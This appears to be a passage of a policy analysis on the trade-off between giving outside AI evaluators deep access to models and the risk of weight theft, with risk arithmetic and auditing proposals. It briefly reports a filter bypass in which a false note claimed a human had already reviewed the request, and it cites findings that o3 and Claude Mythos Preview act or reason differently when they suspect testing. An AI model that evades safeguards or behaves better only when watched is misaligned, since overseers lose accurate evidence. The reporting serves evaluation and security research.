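A developer has to estimate the added risk separately for each thing it wants to protect. An evaluator that could never leak the weights might still be quite likely to lose a login or a confidential report.

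### Where the model goes wrong

Real thieves choose their targets, so suppose a thief makes one attempt a year, against whichever organisation is easiest to rob. The overall risk of theft is then the same as that organisation's chance of losing the weights. If a hardened developer has a 5% chance and its evaluators each have a 2% chance, the evaluators add no risk. But if one evaluator had a 20% chance, the overall risk would rise from 5% to 20% for the hardened developer and stay at 30% for the poorly defended one.

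For the same reason, e can change over time. When developers become harder to steal from, thieves have more reason to try evaluators, so an evaluator's clean record from earlier years is weak evidence about later ones. Developers may not yet be secure enough to cause this shift. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) notes that Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with RAND's SL2, which isn't designed to stop states.

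Break-ins are also correlated. If all five evaluators relied on the same contractor and always failed together, they would count as one, and the hardened developer's total would be about 7% instead of 14%. The 14% assumes independent break-ins, which is close to the worst case for a single developer, because the total cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, 5% + 5 × 2% = 15%. But when evaluators share a contractor, a single failure can affect several developers at once, as Irregular's open internet connection did.

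Finally, the formula covers employees' access in d but leaves out cloud companies and customers, who need terms of their own. For example, about 50 organisations received access to Claude Mythos Preview. If each had an independent 2% chance of losing a login within a year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 64%. Adding five evaluators with the same chance would raise it to 67%. Evaluators account for a larger share of the risk for models with reduced safeguards, because ordinary customers don't get access to those models.

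### When testing pays for itself

Outside testing can also make theft less likely, if it leads the developer to fix weaknesses in its own security. Suppose it cuts the poorly defended developer's risk from 30% to 20%:

1 − 0.80 × 0.98^5 ≈ 0.28

The total risk is now slightly below the developer's original 30%, even though five other organisations hold the weights. For the total to equal 30%, testing would have to lower the developer's own risk to about 22.6%.

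Giving evaluators the weights can't lower the hardened developer's total risk of theft, because even if testing cut the developer's own risk from 5% to zero, the evaluators would leave it with nearly 10%. To justify testing, the developer would need to keep the weights away from evaluators, find much safer evaluators or have another reason to test.

| Case | Poorly defended developer | Hardened developer |
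|---|---|---|
| No evaluators | 30% | 5% |
| Five evaluators with copies, independent | 37% | 14% |
| Five evaluators with copies that always fail together | 31% | 7% |
| Five evaluators that can only send queries | 30% | 5% |
| Five independent evaluators with copies, whose testing cuts the developer's own risk by a third | 28% | 13% |

### What outside testers have improved

The best-documented improvements are to safeguards and products. Between May and August 2025, the UK's AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, according to OpenAI. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by fixing how it enforced its rules, and it retrained some of its filters. AISI also found configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. By the end, AISI thought that anyone searching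 for a universal way past the safeguards would set off so many alerts that OpenAI would eventually ban them.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows the value of giving testers time, because a shorter test might have ended with the wrong conclusion. CAISI found two flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it found a way to exploit them that would have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

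Government testers got past early versions of Anthropic's filters by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the request, a weakness Anthropic then patched. The testers also found a more sophisticated universal method, which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards to address that whole class of attack. NIST credits CAISI's research with security improvements at both companies.

All these organisations have an interest in describing their cooperation as a success, and none of the accounts includes measurements of security before and after it. But the flaws were specific, and a company is unlikely to redesign its safeguards over a trivial problem.

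However, the improvements mostly don't affect d. A better filter stops customers from misusing a model but doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights, and the flaws in ChatGPT Agent endangered users' accounts rather than the weights. The cut from 30% to 20% is therefore hypothetical. The closest evidence for it comes from the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

### What tests can miss

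Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that safety tests can prove that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. They cite a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Better tools can therefore make a test more accurate without riskier access.

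Some tests need deeper access. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the nonprofit AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed mentions of being tested from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An ordinary API doesn't let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning.

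Even evaluators who read that reasoning can miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a possible test in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity found unspoken signs of suspicion in 6.5%. Apollo would benefit from more access, but these figures support its argument that outsiders who see only text will miss something.

Theft can also make earlier tests less useful. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a test for misuse works only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators may have that advantage because they can fine-tune a model or use a version without safety training. Once attackers have the weights, they can do the same, so a developer can no longer assume that they will find less than the evaluators did.

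### Auditing the developer's security

An outside evaluator would reduce d most by examining the developer's own defences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for this. Independent auditors would examine a whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. Theft of weights is one of the risks they would cover. They would check whether the company's security claims were true and whether its practices met the relevant standards.

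The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit provides. They are different from the access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely largely on the company's statements, for a few weeks or months | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
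| AAL-2 | Gather direct evidence over several months | Long-running concealment; problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with white-box access | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Check claims in ways that hold up even if a well-funded company tries to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

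Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. The cost estimates are loose, but even AAL-2 looks cheap beside a frontier training run, which Delaney and Acharya put at nearly $1 billion in 2025. An AAL-2 audit should catch failures of basic security controls, which might well include a standing login that opens too many models.

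The higher levels could add more theft risk, because several auditing organisations would have deep access for years. If five auditors each had a 2% chance a year of losing something important, the chance of at least one doing so within three years would be about 26% (1 − 0.98^15). To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored laptops or having them work on the company's premises. They also suggest dividing the work so that auditors see different parts, and showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the team.

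An auditor that has seen several developers' defences can tell one with weak defences what the others do better, but it might also carry secrets from one competitor to another.

Under the proposal, if a developer refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. Someone independent would settle disputes about whether the justification was adequate. A company with a real security problem could then explain it, while a refusal meant only to avoid scrutiny would count against the company in the published result.

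Staff of METR, Apollo Research and AVERI were among the many people who wrote the paper, and they would probably get more work if companies adopted the system it proposes. That system mostly doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1, but nobody has shown that an audit of this kind makes weights harder to steal.

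### Should access wait until evaluators are secure?

Hardly anyone in this debate wants outside testing to stop, but some organisations have put security first. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models until evaluators accepted new precautions. RAND's rules for SL4 permanently bar third parties from accessing the weights.

The US Commerce Department went further in June 2026. Its export controls covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

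The argument for waiting is that a developer can run a test later but can't get stolen weights back. This matters more while a model is still internal. Delaney and Acharya argue that a rival that wants to catch up with the leaders has to steal a model at that stage, which is also when evaluators do their most valuable work.

Delay has drawbacks too, because developers keep training and releasing models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, Axios reported, and some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. If they are right, evaluators who have to wait until just before release will start too late. But earlier testing would also give outsiders logins when a model is most valuable to a thief.

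Delaney and Acharya accept the risk that evaluators add. They consider unreleased models a serious target for foreign governments, yet want CAISI to test models earlier in development. They also want the government to help developers defend themselves by sharing intelligence about attackers and running mock attacks.

### Is security sometimes an excuse?

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak a developer's secrets, and that safeguards from other industries can probably deal with the risk. They conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the problems, partly because companies often invite outside testers without being legally required to. But these invitations only show that companies think the access they already give is worthwhile, while the debate is about deeper access, which they mostly refuse.

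RUSI's commentary expresses more concern about how governments and companies use security to justify their decisions. It accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but raises questions about who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are wrongly shut out. It contrasts the European Union's powers, which are set out in law, with the classified threshold in the American executive order of June 2026.

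A developer has a motive to exaggerate the danger, because it pays for the staff time a test takes and may suffer if the results are embarrassing, while the public gets much of the benefit. Outsiders usually can't check a claim that access would be unsafe, because the evidence is confidential. But no public case appears to prove that a developer used security as a pretext for limiting access, and Anthropic hasn't explained why AISI missed the early testing of Mythos 5.1.

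The first recommendation in RUSI's main study is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". Hurel and colleagues explain that tests should go ahead without unnecessary barriers, which leaves room for disagreement about which barriers are necessary. The study also recommends a compulsory security check before an evaluator gets access, so the first recommendation can't mean that developers should let in evaluators with poor defences. A sensible reading is that a developer that finds a security problem should look for a safer way to run the test before cancelling it.

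Google supported the study, but evaluators also took part. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists Charles Foster of METR and George Balston of AVERI among the project's participants. Google and the evaluators have opposing interests, so the recommendation is somewhat more credible than if only one side had taken part.

### Matching access to security

A compromise is to give deeper access only where security is good enough. Hurel and colleagues want protections that suit each type of access instead of blanket restrictions. Across all the risks in their matrix, they rate changing a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, and ordinary queries and test results as the least. They also suggest tiering access by an evaluator's clearance or the scope of the test.

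A small nonprofit with ordinary defences could query a model with almost no effect on the risk to its weights, but a developer would demand much stronger security before handing over a copy. However, the best testers may not have the best security. A specialist group with ten employees could be excellent at detecting deception and still be unable to afford a security team.

Developers can have evaluators work in a secure environment, so that the security of the evaluators' own offices matters less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that such arrangements can allow deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security, but acknowledges that developers have not yet put in place everything that is possible. Apollo Research expects sensitive tests to take place in isolated environments and says that developers need to start building them now.

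The remaining disagreement is largely about who has to prove what. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to show that they are secure before they get access. Both rules can be met when there is plenty of time, but a test due to start next week may go ahead under Apollo's rule and not under Hurel's, because the evaluators may not have time to show that they are secure.

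### What measurements would decide it?

Let a be the chance that giving access leads to a serious theft that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and L the harm that theft would do. Let b be the chance that the test prevents some other disaster, and H the harm of that disaster. Access is then worth giving if

bH > aL

For example, if a were 0.5% and b were 2%, the test would be worthwhile unless the theft was more than four times as harmful as the disaster. People who want to narrow access tend to think a or L is large, while people who want to widen it tend to think b or H is large. The two sides might disagree even if they had the same figures, because part of L falls on the developer as lost business, whereas H could fall mostly on the public.

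Counting break-ins would be a slow way to estimate the risk. If each of 20 evaluators had a 2% chance of a serious breach per year, there would be about a two-thirds chance that none of them had one in a given year. It would take about 150 evaluator-years without a serious breach to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2%, which is more than seven years for 20 evaluators. Even that assumes evaluators notice and report every breach.

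Developers could learn more quickly by hiring the same professional hackers to attack both themselves and their evaluators, with the same budget and goal, such as obtaining a login to an unreleased model. This would show which organisation was easier to steal from, though not the exact probability of theft. Repeating the attack on the developer after an audit would show whether the audit had reduced d.

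Hurel and colleagues also suggest that companies share information about incidents, and cite as a model a forum that technology companies use to coordinate against terrorism. Sharing information about near-misses, such as the attempts on METR, would be particularly useful because they are more common than successful thefts.

To estimate b, a developer could plant a hidden flaw in a test version of a model and ask two equally skilled teams to find it. One team would only be able to query the model, while the other would have white-box access on the developer's servers. Repeating this with many kinds of flaw would show how often the deeper access helped. If the query-only team found nearly everything, the extra risk would be hard to justify. If it regularly missed dangerous flaws that the other team found, the developer would need a much better reason to refuse deeper access than a general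 worry about theft.
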